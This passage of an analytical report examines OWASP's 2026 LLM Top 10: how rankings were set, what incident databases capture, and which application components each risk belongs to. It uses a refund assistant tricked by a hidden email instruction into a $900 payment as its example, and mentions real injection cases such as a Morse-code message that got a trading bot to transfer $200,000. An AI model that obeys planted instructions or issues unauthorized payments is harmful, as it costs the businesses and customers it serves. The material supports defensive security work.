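Excessive Agency has the firmest support of the three entries that rose. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity describes it as the risk on which expert judgment and the records agree most clearly. Invicti repeats this, but also calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the one entry where the two fully agree. Both statements can be true if the first is about direction and the second is about rank. The vote and the records both supported moving Excessive Agency up from sixth place, while they seem to have given Sensitive Information Disclosure about the same rank. Respan reports that OWASP has its highest confidence in Sensitive Information Disclosure.

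Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objects to Excessive Agency's high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it will leave companies with a less secure system. But this is an argument about the remedy, and even if he is right, agents with too much power may still cause damage as often as the votes and incident records suggest.

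### Why voters and records disagreed about misinformation

OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation was mostly about people who trust fluent answers too much. The 2026 entry also covers programs that act on those answers. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical security flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The refund assistant's invented 90-day return period could cause a similar problem. A clerk may catch the mistake if the assistant only drafts replies, but an assistant that can also issue refunds may pay every customer who returns a kettle in the third month.

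Invicti thinks voters underrated misinformation because they were picturing the chatbots of a few years ago. Mend.io (2026), which sells application security tools, suggests instead that people who work in security think mainly about attackers, while many recorded failures involve no attacker. The voters also moved Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption up the list, so they can't have been thinking only of old chatbots. Mend.io's explanation therefore seems more convincing, to the extent that the voters came from security.

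Mend.io also claims that the most expensive failures are the ones without an attacker. The ranking doesn't support this because, according to the published accounts, it counts records rather than money lost. Suppose wrong answers lead a shop to overpay by $20 on 100 occasions, and a hidden instruction makes it lose $50,000 once. Misinformation would then have 100 times as many records, even though it lost the shop only $2,000 in total.

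The vote and the count therefore measure different things, as Patel also points out. Practitioners vote on what concerns them, which presumably includes how bad a failure could be, while the count covers what has happened, so a gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean the voters were wrong. The count also depends on the mix of databases, because a database of AI harms will contain many more wrong answers than a database of software flaws.

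Misinformation ranks two places higher than in the 2025 edition, while Respan writes that the evidence pulled it up "several places". The first figure compares the two published lists, but the effect of the incident records is the difference between the 2026 list and what the 2026 vote alone would have produced. If voters put misinformation tenth this time, for example, the records lifted it three places, to seventh.

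### Averaging the ranks does not give the published order

The simplest way to apply the weights would be to average each entry's two ranks, with the lowest average coming first:

average = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the records

Prompt Injection ranked first in the vote and below tenth in the records. If it was twelfth, its weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. An entry ranked second in both would average 2 and take first place. Sensitive Information Disclosure is the obvious candidate, because the vote and the records agreed on it.

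Assuming eleventh place in the records instead of twelfth changes the result little. Eleventh is the best possible rank for an entry outside the top ten, and it still gives Prompt Injection an average of 3.5. Prompt Injection would then stay ahead of the runner-up in the vote only if that runner-up ranked below eighth in the records. That would be another large disagreement between the vote and the records, and the accounts describe only two, over Prompt Injection and Misinformation.

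A weighted average fits Misinformation better. If it ranked ninth in the vote and second in the records, its average is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its final position.

A rule that uses scores instead of ranks could produce the published order, because scores preserve the size of a lead. In this invented example, each entry gets up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the records:

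| Entry | Vote points | Record points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |

Prompt Injection ranks first here because it is 30 points ahead in the vote. If Sensitive Information Disclosure had 80 vote points, its total would be 80 and it would rank first instead. So whether the published order follows from the weights may depend on how far ahead Prompt Injection was in the vote.

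Invicti and Respan both describe the gap for Misinformation as the widest on the list, which is a small hint that OWASP used scores or ranked more than ten entries. In a ranking of only ten, that gap could be at most nine places, and Prompt Injection fell by at least ten.

The leads may also have used judgment. ReversingLabs reports that the balance of vote and data determines every final ranking, which suggests a formula. But Invicti calls the defense effect the main reason that Prompt Injection kept first place, which suggests that the leads chose to set its low count aside. If they did, the weights did not determine every rank. It is also possible that a formula put Prompt Injection first and the defense effect only explains why its count was low.

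Neither OWASP's announcement nor the press and vendor accounts include a scoring formula or define the "tier" by which the records can move an entry. Anyone with the vote totals, the count for each category and the formula could work out which of these happened.

### Does the defense effect explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the scarcity of prompt injection in the records to the defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This explanation is reasonable, since a low incident count can reflect good defenses and doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

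But the count can be low for reasons other than strong defenses. It equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of those that are published, and the share of those that the classifier files under prompt injection. The next table uses invented figures to show how different combinations give the same count.

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Published | Filed as prompt injection | Recorded cases |
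|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Few attackers | 200 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Little reporting | 10,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 5 |
| Filed under the consequence | 10,000 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5 |

The five recorded cases could mean that 100 attacks succeeded despite strong defenses, or that 5,000 succeeded and few were reported. These situations call for different responses, and in the second, a company that took the low count as a sign of safety would be badly wrong. Invicti nevertheless says that low counts "mean the defenses are working". DCOD likewise credits massive filtering by companies, but gives no figures for how much the filters stop.

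OWASP's categories encourage people to file incidents by consequence rather than cause. Prompt injection is a cause of damage, while Misinformation and Sensitive Information Disclosure are kinds of damage. People usually notice the damage first and may never learn the cause. In the case of the $900 refund, the shop sees an improper payment, and a record that mentions only the payment looks like Excessive Agency. According to Respan's summary, that category applies regardless of what made the model misbehave. If the classifiers gave each record a single category, many injections could be filed under other categories.

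The known results fit this explanation fairly well. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation, which are kinds of damage, ranked high in the records, while Prompt Injection ranked low, but that is only three entries. If the explanation is right, Data and Model Poisoning should also be rarer in the records than in the vote, since it is another way in, but the accounts don't give its position. A more direct test would be to count how many of a few hundred incidents filed under Excessive Agency, Misinformation and Sensitive Information Disclosure began with an injected instruction, according to the original reports.

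Under-reporting is also plausible, since a shop that loses $900 to a trick has little reason to publicize it. The vulnerability databases in the corpus list product flaws, which stay on record even if a customer's filter blocks every attack. The defense effect therefore fits records of attacks better than records of flaws.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- Logs of blocked attempts would show whether attackers are trying. If filters at many companies stop thousands of injections a month, a lack of attackers can't be the reason for the low count. Such logs include false alarms and leave out the attacks that got through, so they need checking by hand.
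- Red-team tests would show whether the defenses work. Testers could run the same attacks against an application with its defenses on and then off. A fall in the success rate from 50 percent to 1 percent would support OWASP, and a fall to 40 percent would not.
- Bug-bounty reports, for which companies pay outsiders who find flaws, would show how much stays private. Many valid reports of prompt injection with few matching public records would point to under-reporting.

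Comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones would be better still, because if defenses are preventing attacks from succeeding, more should succeed against the poorly defended group. Invicti calls injection through images, audio and video "mostly undefended". If that is right, a shortage of recorded attacks of that kind must have a cause other than defenses, such as few attempts or poor reporting.

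Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that people in the field now regard prompt injection as unavoidable. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that defenses stop most injections before they fool the model. They fit better with defenses that prevent harm afterward. Suppose a hidden instruction fools the refund assistant, but every payment above $50 needs a clerk's approval and the clerk refuses. The injection succeeded, but the shop lost nothing and no public record exists. This would still be an effect of defenses, but of the payment limit rather than the email filter.

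The distinction matters for budgets. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. A low incident count can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't record which defense prevented the losses.

The leads could also apply the defense effect selectively. Companies spend money on protecting their supply chains and confidential data too, so defenses could also explain a low count for either of those risks. If the leads discount a low count only when practitioners are very worried about the risk, the records can confirm the voters' first choice but never count against it. The leads could avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would show a defense effect and looking for it in every category.

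The shop could send a test copy of the assistant 100 emails with hidden refund instructions and count the payouts, first with the filter and the payment limit both on, then with each switched off in turn. This would show which of the two defenses is protecting the shop's money, though it wouldn't explain OWASP's count.

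## What do incident records show, and what do they miss?

The typical advisory about LLM software describes a coding flaw that lets an attacker run commands, while the typical news report about problems with AI describes a fake video or a cloned voice. The two kinds of record are worth looking at separately because OWASP pooled them in the corpus for its 2026 list.

### Advisories about LLM software

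GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, also keeps a public database of advisories. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched it for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 packages (software that other programs install and use).

A keyword search also turns up packages that have little to do with LLMs, so the team read each package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages would lose their purpose without an LLM, and these accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear in LLM applications, such as databases for retrieval. The team excluded the other 35 advisories and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two authors independently assigned each sampled advisory one or more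 categories from OWASP's 2025 list.

| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

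Supply Chain ranks first partly because of the choice of records. GitHub advisories cover software that other people install, so almost any flaw they report is a supply chain problem for somebody. If the refund plug-in doesn't check which card it is paying, that is an ordinary bug for its supplier but a supply chain problem for the shop that installed it. The two annotators applied the label to fewer than half of the advisories, so they must have used a narrower definition, and other readers might choose a different one.

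The next four categories are too close together to rank, because another random sample from the same 260 advisories could easily put them in a different order. The zero counts are also uncertain. If two of the 260 advisories had been about misinformation, a random sample of 100 would have missed both more than a third of the time.

Advisories about misinformation are also unlikely because when an application invents a return period, there is usually no faulty package to report. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that the zero counts may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk. Misinformation's high rank in OWASP's records therefore probably comes mostly from the one harm database among its four sources.

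The annotators labeled advisories "miscellaneous" if they fitted none of the ten categories. Shifat and colleagues don't report how many there were, but their other figures imply about 17 of the 100 advisories. The ten categories account for 136 labels. Judging by how often each pair of categories occurred together, the 37 advisories with several labels used about 90 of these. That leaves about 46 for the 63 advisories with a single label, so the other 17 or so must have been miscellaneous. If this arithmetic is right, OWASP's list did not cover about one in six of the advisories, even though they concerned the software it was written for.

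The 37 advisories with several labels often describe a chain of failures. Supply Chain and Excessive Agency appeared together in 12 advisories. Prompt Injection appeared with Improper Output Handling in ten and with Excessive Agency in ten, and seven advisories had all three labels. In one of these seven, an attacker's text influenced the values a model passed to a tool, and the system forwarded them unchecked to a component that executes commands. The $900 refund involved much the same chain of failures, but it ended in a payment.

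Most of the code flaws were of long-known types. Among the 295 advisories, the most common CWE entries were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it and may run an attacker's code. For example, a flaw in the package spacy-llm let attackers run code on a server through a prompt template. The advisory correctly lists this as code injection, but the CWE label doesn't show that the attack used a prompt template.

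Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of new types of weakness specific to LLMs. Their finding shows that ordinary code review is still worth doing, but it is weak evidence that LLMs bring no new types of flaw. People who file an advisory choose from the existing CWE entries, so they would tend to file a new type of flaw under the closest existing one. If a model follows instructions written in white text in an email while all the code around it works as designed, there may be no advisory.

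### How closely the two annotators agreed

Shifat and colleagues report two measures of agreement between the annotators, a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Both correct for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck, and both use the same formula:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measures differ only in how they estimate chance agreement, but this difference matters a lot when a label is rare.

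Suppose two people check whether each of 100 advisories fits one category. Both apply the label to the same 8, each applies it to 2 that the other leaves out, and neither applies it to the other 88. They agree on 96 of the 100, and each has labeled 10 percent of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for how often two people would agree if they guessed at random at those rates. They would agree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78.

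Gwet's AC1 assumes that people guess only in doubtful cases, and that few cases are doubtful when a label applies to almost all or almost none of them. For a yes-or-no label whose two answers have average shares of 0.1 and 0.9, its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With observed agreement of 0.96, AC1 is (0.96 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.95.

These invented annotators get almost the same two scores as the real ones. Rare labels tend to produce a gap like the one between 0.76 and 0.95, so it is no cause for alarm. But the 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the agreement in the example is on the 88 advisories where the label plainly doesn't apply. Of the 12 advisories that at least one annotator labeled, the two agreed on only 8.

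Shifat and colleagues give only one overall figure for each measure, so readers can't tell which categories caused the disagreements. A separate figure for Supply Chain would be especially useful because so much depends on what the annotators counted as part of that category.

### Records of harm

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harm and near harm in which AI systems are implicated. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, so what a fairly small group of people reads influences which incidents the database includes.

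The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and LLMs classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026. This number includes some duplicates because the software processes news in four-day windows. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor can count one event more than once when articles about it appear months apart.

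An older study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers only deliberate misuse. It draws on 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten, people used a system's ordinary abilities for bad ends rather than attacking the system. The next table counts how often each of these tactics occurred with each medium. One case can count more than once.

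| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Inventing online personas | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Fabricating evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Using or altering someone's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
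| Infringing intellectual property | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Sexual material depicting children | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tailoring content to a target | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeiting a brand or work | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

Of the 258 entries, 180 (70 percent) involve images, audio or video. In one case, scammers used generated likenesses of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call to get the worker to transfer $25 million. The scam did not depend on a flaw in any software package, so an advisory database would not record it.

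Almost all attacks on AI systems themselves were research demonstrations, including all 11 prompt injections. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world compromises. In one, artists used a tool to spoil their pictures as training data, and in the other, somebody modified a chatbot to give uncensored answers. They caution that more attacks may have happened without publicity.

Their method also favored some kinds of cases. The search terms included "deepfake" and the names of several image generators, but not "prompt injection" or "jailbreak". They excluded accidents and malfunctions by definition, so the dataset could not have included an invented return policy. Misinformation in OWASP's sense is therefore missing from their cases. It is also missing from the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labeled, but for an unrelated reason.

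### How much of the record is synthetic media?

The news site Cybernews found fake audio, video or images in 179 of the AIID's 346 incidents for 2025, or 52 percent, according to TechRound. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 relied on deepfakes.

The most recent figures come from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, who sorted the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Four groups consist largely of synthetic media:

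- scams and impersonation (27)
- political influence operations (25)
- sexual abuse and intimate images (12)
- other misuse of identity and likeness (12)

Together they contain 76 incidents, or 51 percent. This is an approximation, because a few of the 76 involve no fake media. In one, Gemini and Grok misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

The deepfake share over the database's whole history is much lower. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, with almost none before 2023. The database's numbering had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), so deepfakes make up roughly 24 percent of the total.

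The change from a quarter to a half probably reflects a real increase, since convincing generators only became widely available in the last few years. But editors' choices also affect the share. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents are from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 political ones, and all 15 involve AI-generated or manipulated media. Without them, the four groups would make up 61 of 133 incidents, or 46 percent. So one editor's search raised the quarterly share by about five percentage points. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

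These percentages also describe AI incidents in general, including robotaxi collisions, not just incidents involving LLM applications. Many of the fakes came from image, voice or video generators that may not have been part of an LLM application. A business whose assistant only writes text can't infer from these figures that half of its risk comes from deepfakes.

### What gets into each source

Advisories record defects that somebody can fix. About 80 percent of those Shifat and colleagues collected already had a fix. An advisory can be issued even if nobody has been harmed, but it is mainly useful when customers have something to install. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often fix a flaw without telling anyone. The refund rules the shop's developers wrote for their own use won't appear in an advisory either.

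The press records harm that readers can see and understand. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it reaches a public database. In the case of the $900 refund:

1. Somebody at the shop has to notice the payment.
2. They have to work out that the AI system was at fault.
3. They have to keep a record, such as the email and the assistant's logs.
4. The record has to reach someone who will report it.
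5. The database has to pick up the report.
6. The incident has to fit the database's definition.

Small differences at each filter add up quickly. If half of all fraudulent refunds got through each one, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. If 90 percent of celebrity deepfakes got through each one, more than half would. The deepfakes would then look about 34 times as common as the refunds even if there were equally many of both. (These percentages are invented, as nobody knows the real ones.)

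News-based records also capture sudden events better than slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a single event to report. All of the study's accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none came from children.

Blocked attacks seldom appear in either kind of source. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts near misses, but a journalist is unlikely to hear about an email that a filter stopped. Quiet settlements are missing too, such as when a shop compensates a customer whose address leaked and the customer agrees not to talk about it.

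Companies rarely fill this gap themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 incidents had reported them in their filings to the US securities regulator. They had reported only 33, or 1.7 percent. These omissions may have been legal, because the rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a single bad answer from a chatbot usually doesn't. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but these go to the authorities, not the public.

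Public interest in AI also affects the counts. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that reports in the AIID rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), more attention to AI leads to more reports, but any one failure may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The 50 percent annual rise therefore reflects changes in use and newsworthiness as well as harm.

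### How the mix of sources reverses a ranking

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Prompt Injection or Misinformation is more common. The numbers in this example are invented. In the advisory database, 20 percent of records are about Prompt Injection and 1 percent are about Misinformation. In the database of harm reports, 2 percent are about Prompt Injection and 15 percent are about Misinformation. The analyst collects 1,000 records in total.

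| Mix of records | Prompt Injection | Misinformation | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 advisories, 100 harm reports | 180 + 2 = 182 | 9 + 15 = 24 | Prompt Injection |
| 100 advisories, 900 harm reports | 20 + 18 = 38 | 1 + 135 = 136 | Misinformation |

Prompt Injection seems more than seven times as common as Misinformation when most of the records are advisories, but Misinformation seems more than three times as common as Prompt Injection when most are harm reports. Only the mix of records differs between the two cases; the events in the world and the contents of each database are the same. The two categories switch order at about 406 advisories per 1,000 records.

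The mix of records often depends on which database is easiest to download. GitHub's advisories have structured fields such as package, version and severity. The OECD's monitor limits each download to 100 results, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine several downloads.

Collecting more records doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. Averaging the percentages from each database prevents the larger one from dominating, but the analyst still has to choose how much to weight each database. Publishing the two counts side by side is more informative because it shows that Prompt Injection leads among product flaws and Misinformation among reported harms, which a combined ranking would hide.

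### What the counts can be used for

A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen outside a laboratory. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AIID to verify particular cases but not to measure volume, because inclusion is "curation-driven rather than incidence-driven". Incidents also make good test cases. The AIID recently added a petition to a Brazilian labor court with a hidden instruction that was reportedly meant to manipulate an AI system. A tester could adapt it for the shop's mailbox in a few minutes. Someone who maintains a taxonomy can also try to place each incident in it, to find gaps like the one that left the miscellaneous advisories without a category.

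Incident counts can also give a minimum once duplicates are removed, though the true number may be far higher. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. They then used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that about 4 million conversations had contained such a response.

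The three cases and the 4 million conversations are counts of different things, since most bad replies don't lead to an injury that makes the news. The estimate is also rough, because it relies on people using other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT and getting similar replies. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the news reports are almost no help in working out how often chatbots respond badly.

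To tell whether a system is becoming more dangerous, an analyst also needs to know how much people use it. By the same estimates, bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. A count of incidents would have shown only the increase in bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in this result. They couldn't reach a result for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose how many people they target.

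Comparing years within one database is safer than comparing two databases, because some of the biases cancel out. This works only if the collection method stays the same, and a project like the one on Kosovo can change it.

Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking risks by frequency, and a worse one for ranking them by harm. A low count also doesn't show that a risk will stay rare. Marchal and colleagues found no news reports from 2023 or early 2024 of prompt injection outside research. But the AIID records a report that, in May 2026, somebody used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

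## Which part of an application does each risk belong to?

A developer needs to know which part of an application to change, not just how common a risk is. Some taxonomies therefore sort risks by component rather than by kind of attack or harm. OWASP's list doesn't, but its ten entries can be matched to the components of the refund assistant.

### Sorting risks by module

Most earlier taxonomies started from a model's output and asked what could be wrong with it, according to Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*. They started from the system instead and divided it into four modules:

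- The input module receives users' prompts and filters or limits them.
- The language model module contains the model and its training data.
- The toolchain module contains the software development tools, the hardware and any external tools.
- The output module returns the response, generally after a safeguard has revised it.

The taxonomy has 12 risks, divided into 44 topics. Two of the risks, prompts on unsafe topics and adversarial prompts, belong to the input module. Adversarial prompts include jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection includes goal hijacking (replacing the developer's task with the attacker's) and prompt leaking (getting the model to print its private instructions).

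This arrangement makes it easier to find an owner and a control for each risk. For example, Cui and colleagues trace a privacy leak to three modules. An adversarial prompt may have drawn the data out, the model may have memorized it, or a tool may have a bug. The remedies are better defenses against such prompts, training that protects privacy, and a software fix. In the shop's case, these are jobs for the developer who maintains the email filter, the company that supplies the model, and whoever installs software updates.

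People focused on prompts can easily overlook the toolchain, which carries some risks that better model training wouldn't prevent. For example, Cui and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once leaked users' chat histories because of a flaw in an open-source library for Redis, a data store.

The taxonomy is older than OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions, and the refund assistant doesn't fit it very well. Cui and colleagues describe the input module as the place where users type requests, but the clerk didn't type the $900 instruction. Their input module also covers attacks that plant instructions in web pages and retrieved data. The retrieval store has no module of its own, whereas OWASP has had a separate entry for the store's weaknesses since 2025.

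The output module also fits poorly, because it returns answers to people, while a refund request goes from the model to another program. A developer who adds a check between the model and the refund tool could reasonably classify that check under either output or toolchain.

### Where a risk starts and who can reduce it

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, makes distinctions that Cui and colleagues' modules do not. It divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and lists 15 risks. For each risk, it records what introduces, exposes and mitigates it.

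One of the 15 risks is Model Exfiltration, the theft of a model. Poor security in the systems that store or serve the model introduces this risk, attackers who target those systems expose it, and hardening the systems mitigates it. All three happen in the same systems, so separating them adds little here.

The separation is more useful for the $900 refund. The mailbox introduces the risk by letting a stranger's text into the application, and the refund tool exposes it by turning the model's request into a payment. The shop can mitigate the risk at the mailbox or at the refund tool. Cui and colleagues' taxonomy could also connect the refund to several modules, but wouldn't record what each contributed.

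For each risk, Google also states whether the companies that create a model, the companies that use it, or both can mitigate the risk. Both can act against Model Deployment Tampering, which means unauthorized changes to the components that put a model into service. One control is to use development tools that are secure by default, which Google assigns to users of a model only if they store models. If the shop uses its supplier's model over the internet and stores no copy, it can leave that control to the supplier. A ranked list of ten risks doesn't divide the work between the shop and its supplier in this way.

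The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also maintains a Risk Map, which covers the whole life of an AI system. CoSAI launched in July 2024 and has more than 45 partner organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CoSAI, Omar Santos, who co-chairs its governing board, recommends applying the map by role. His method has four phases, starting with a risk assessment for each role and ending with making the controls part of everyday software development.

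### Scoring a path through several components

An attacker usually has to get through more than one component, so Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score whole attack paths in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* Their worked example is a healthcare assistant with a web application, a source of patient records, a model, outside resources such as translators, and an orchestrator, which is the program that plans the steps and calls the tools.

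The analysis covers three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. Each goal has its own attack-defense tree, with the goal at the top, the steps toward it branching out below, and each defense attached to the step it makes harder.

A path has two stages. The attacker first gains a foothold and then carries out the attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the steps with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard for rating software flaws:

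exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each of the four factors is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the attack gets harder. For example, the privileges factor is smaller if the attacker needs an administrator's account. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step, or from the closest analogy if none match directly.

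They then combine the scores. If the attacker can choose between steps, they use the highest score, which belongs to the easiest step. If the attacker needs several steps, they use the lowest score, which belongs to the hardest.

For prompt injection, they identify five footholds:

| Foothold | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Taking over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Hijacking a user's account | 2.84 |
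| Being a malicious user with legitimate access | 2.84 |
| Intercepting the web session | 2.22 |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 |

The attacker needs only one of these, so the foothold stage scores 3.89. The injection and the whole path also score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add 3.60 for the impact of altered medical guidance, and the total rounds up to 7.5, which CVSS rates as high.

A single defense may lower the path's score less than expected. Protective software on users' computers lowers the score for the first foothold from 3.89 to 2.22. But the attacker can still hijack an account or misuse a legitimate one, so by the same rules the path's score falls only to 2.84. If the hospital also adds multi-factor authentication and stricter limits on what each role can do, the path's score falls to 2.22. Further work on accounts would then not lower it until the hospital also reduces the risks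 from the computers and the web session.

One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's scoring rules is questionable. It sets the complexity of the attack stage by the majority of the footholds and counts ties as high complexity. One of their examples has two easy footholds, and hardening one creates a tie. The attack stage's score then drops from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other foothold. They argue that harder footholds typically leave an attacker in a less permissive environment, but that doesn't apply to an attacker who uses the easy one.

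The method also undervalues some of the shop's best defenses. Anyone can email the shop, so the attacker doesn't need any of the five footholds, and the attack would score 3.89. Requiring a clerk to approve each refund changes the user interaction factor and lowers the score to 2.84, even if the clerk approves every request without reading it. A $50 limit on refunds doesn't change the score, because it reduces the loss rather than the attacker's chances. Nagaraja and Bahsi recognize that some controls limit damage, but they hold the impact constant when they compare defenses. The leads of OWASP's list, in contrast, make limiting the damage central to their advice.

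Prompt injection appears in the trees for all three goals. It can alter medical guidance, extract a patient's details from an earlier conversation, or trap the system in a loop that keeps doctors out.

### The ten entries on the refund assistant

The next table applies OWASP's 2026 entries to the shop's assistant. Some placements are judgment calls, especially for risks that can start in several places.

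| Entry (2026) | Where the fault enters | Where the harm appears | Where a control can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | A customer's email or a retrieved document | Wherever the model's output goes, such as the refund tool | The email filter and the limits on the refund tool |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | A search that returns another customer's details | The reply to the customer | Access rules on the search, or a check of the draft |
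| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The permissions that the developers gave the refund tool | The shop's bank account | The refund tool, through a cap or a clerk's approval |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A refund plug-in or a model from outside | Any component that relies on it | Checks before the shop installs or updates it |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | The company documents or the supplier's training data | Wrong replies and wrong payments | Limits on who can edit the documents; the supplier for training data |
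| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | A very long email or a tool call that keeps failing | The bill for the model, and delays for the clerks | Limits on length, retries and spending |
| LLM07 Misinformation | The model | The customer's inbox or the refund tool | A comparison with the written policy, or a clerk's review |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Confidential rules in the system prompt | A reply that reveals them | The system prompt, by leaving secrets out of it |
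| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The retrieval store | The model's context, or another company that shares the store | Separate stores, or access rules for each company |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Code that passes on the draft without checking it | The clerk's browser | The output renderer |

The harm often appears in a different part of the application from the fault that caused it. If a reply contains another customer's address, the model may only have copied what the search returned. In that case, the fault is a missing access rule in the retrieval store. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP advises teams to authorize access before retrieval. This is safer than instructing the model not to reveal data it has already received.

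The last column omits retraining the model because the shop can't do that. The model's supplier can make it harder to fool, but most of the controls available to the shop are in the ordinary code around the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this is an advantage. A model's permissions can be deterministic even though its behavior is probabilistic. If the refund tool blocks every payment above $50, it will block the $900 payment however persuasive the email is.

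Larry Maccherone of Lumenize worries that companies will respond by adding one gate after another. He told ReversingLabs that an agent produces new behavior each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it in advance, and that companies should work on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. His objection applies less to a $50 limit, which the developers can set without predicting the model's behavior, than to checks for wrong answers about a kettle's warranty. No equally simple rule would catch those, and the shop may learn more from customers' complaints.

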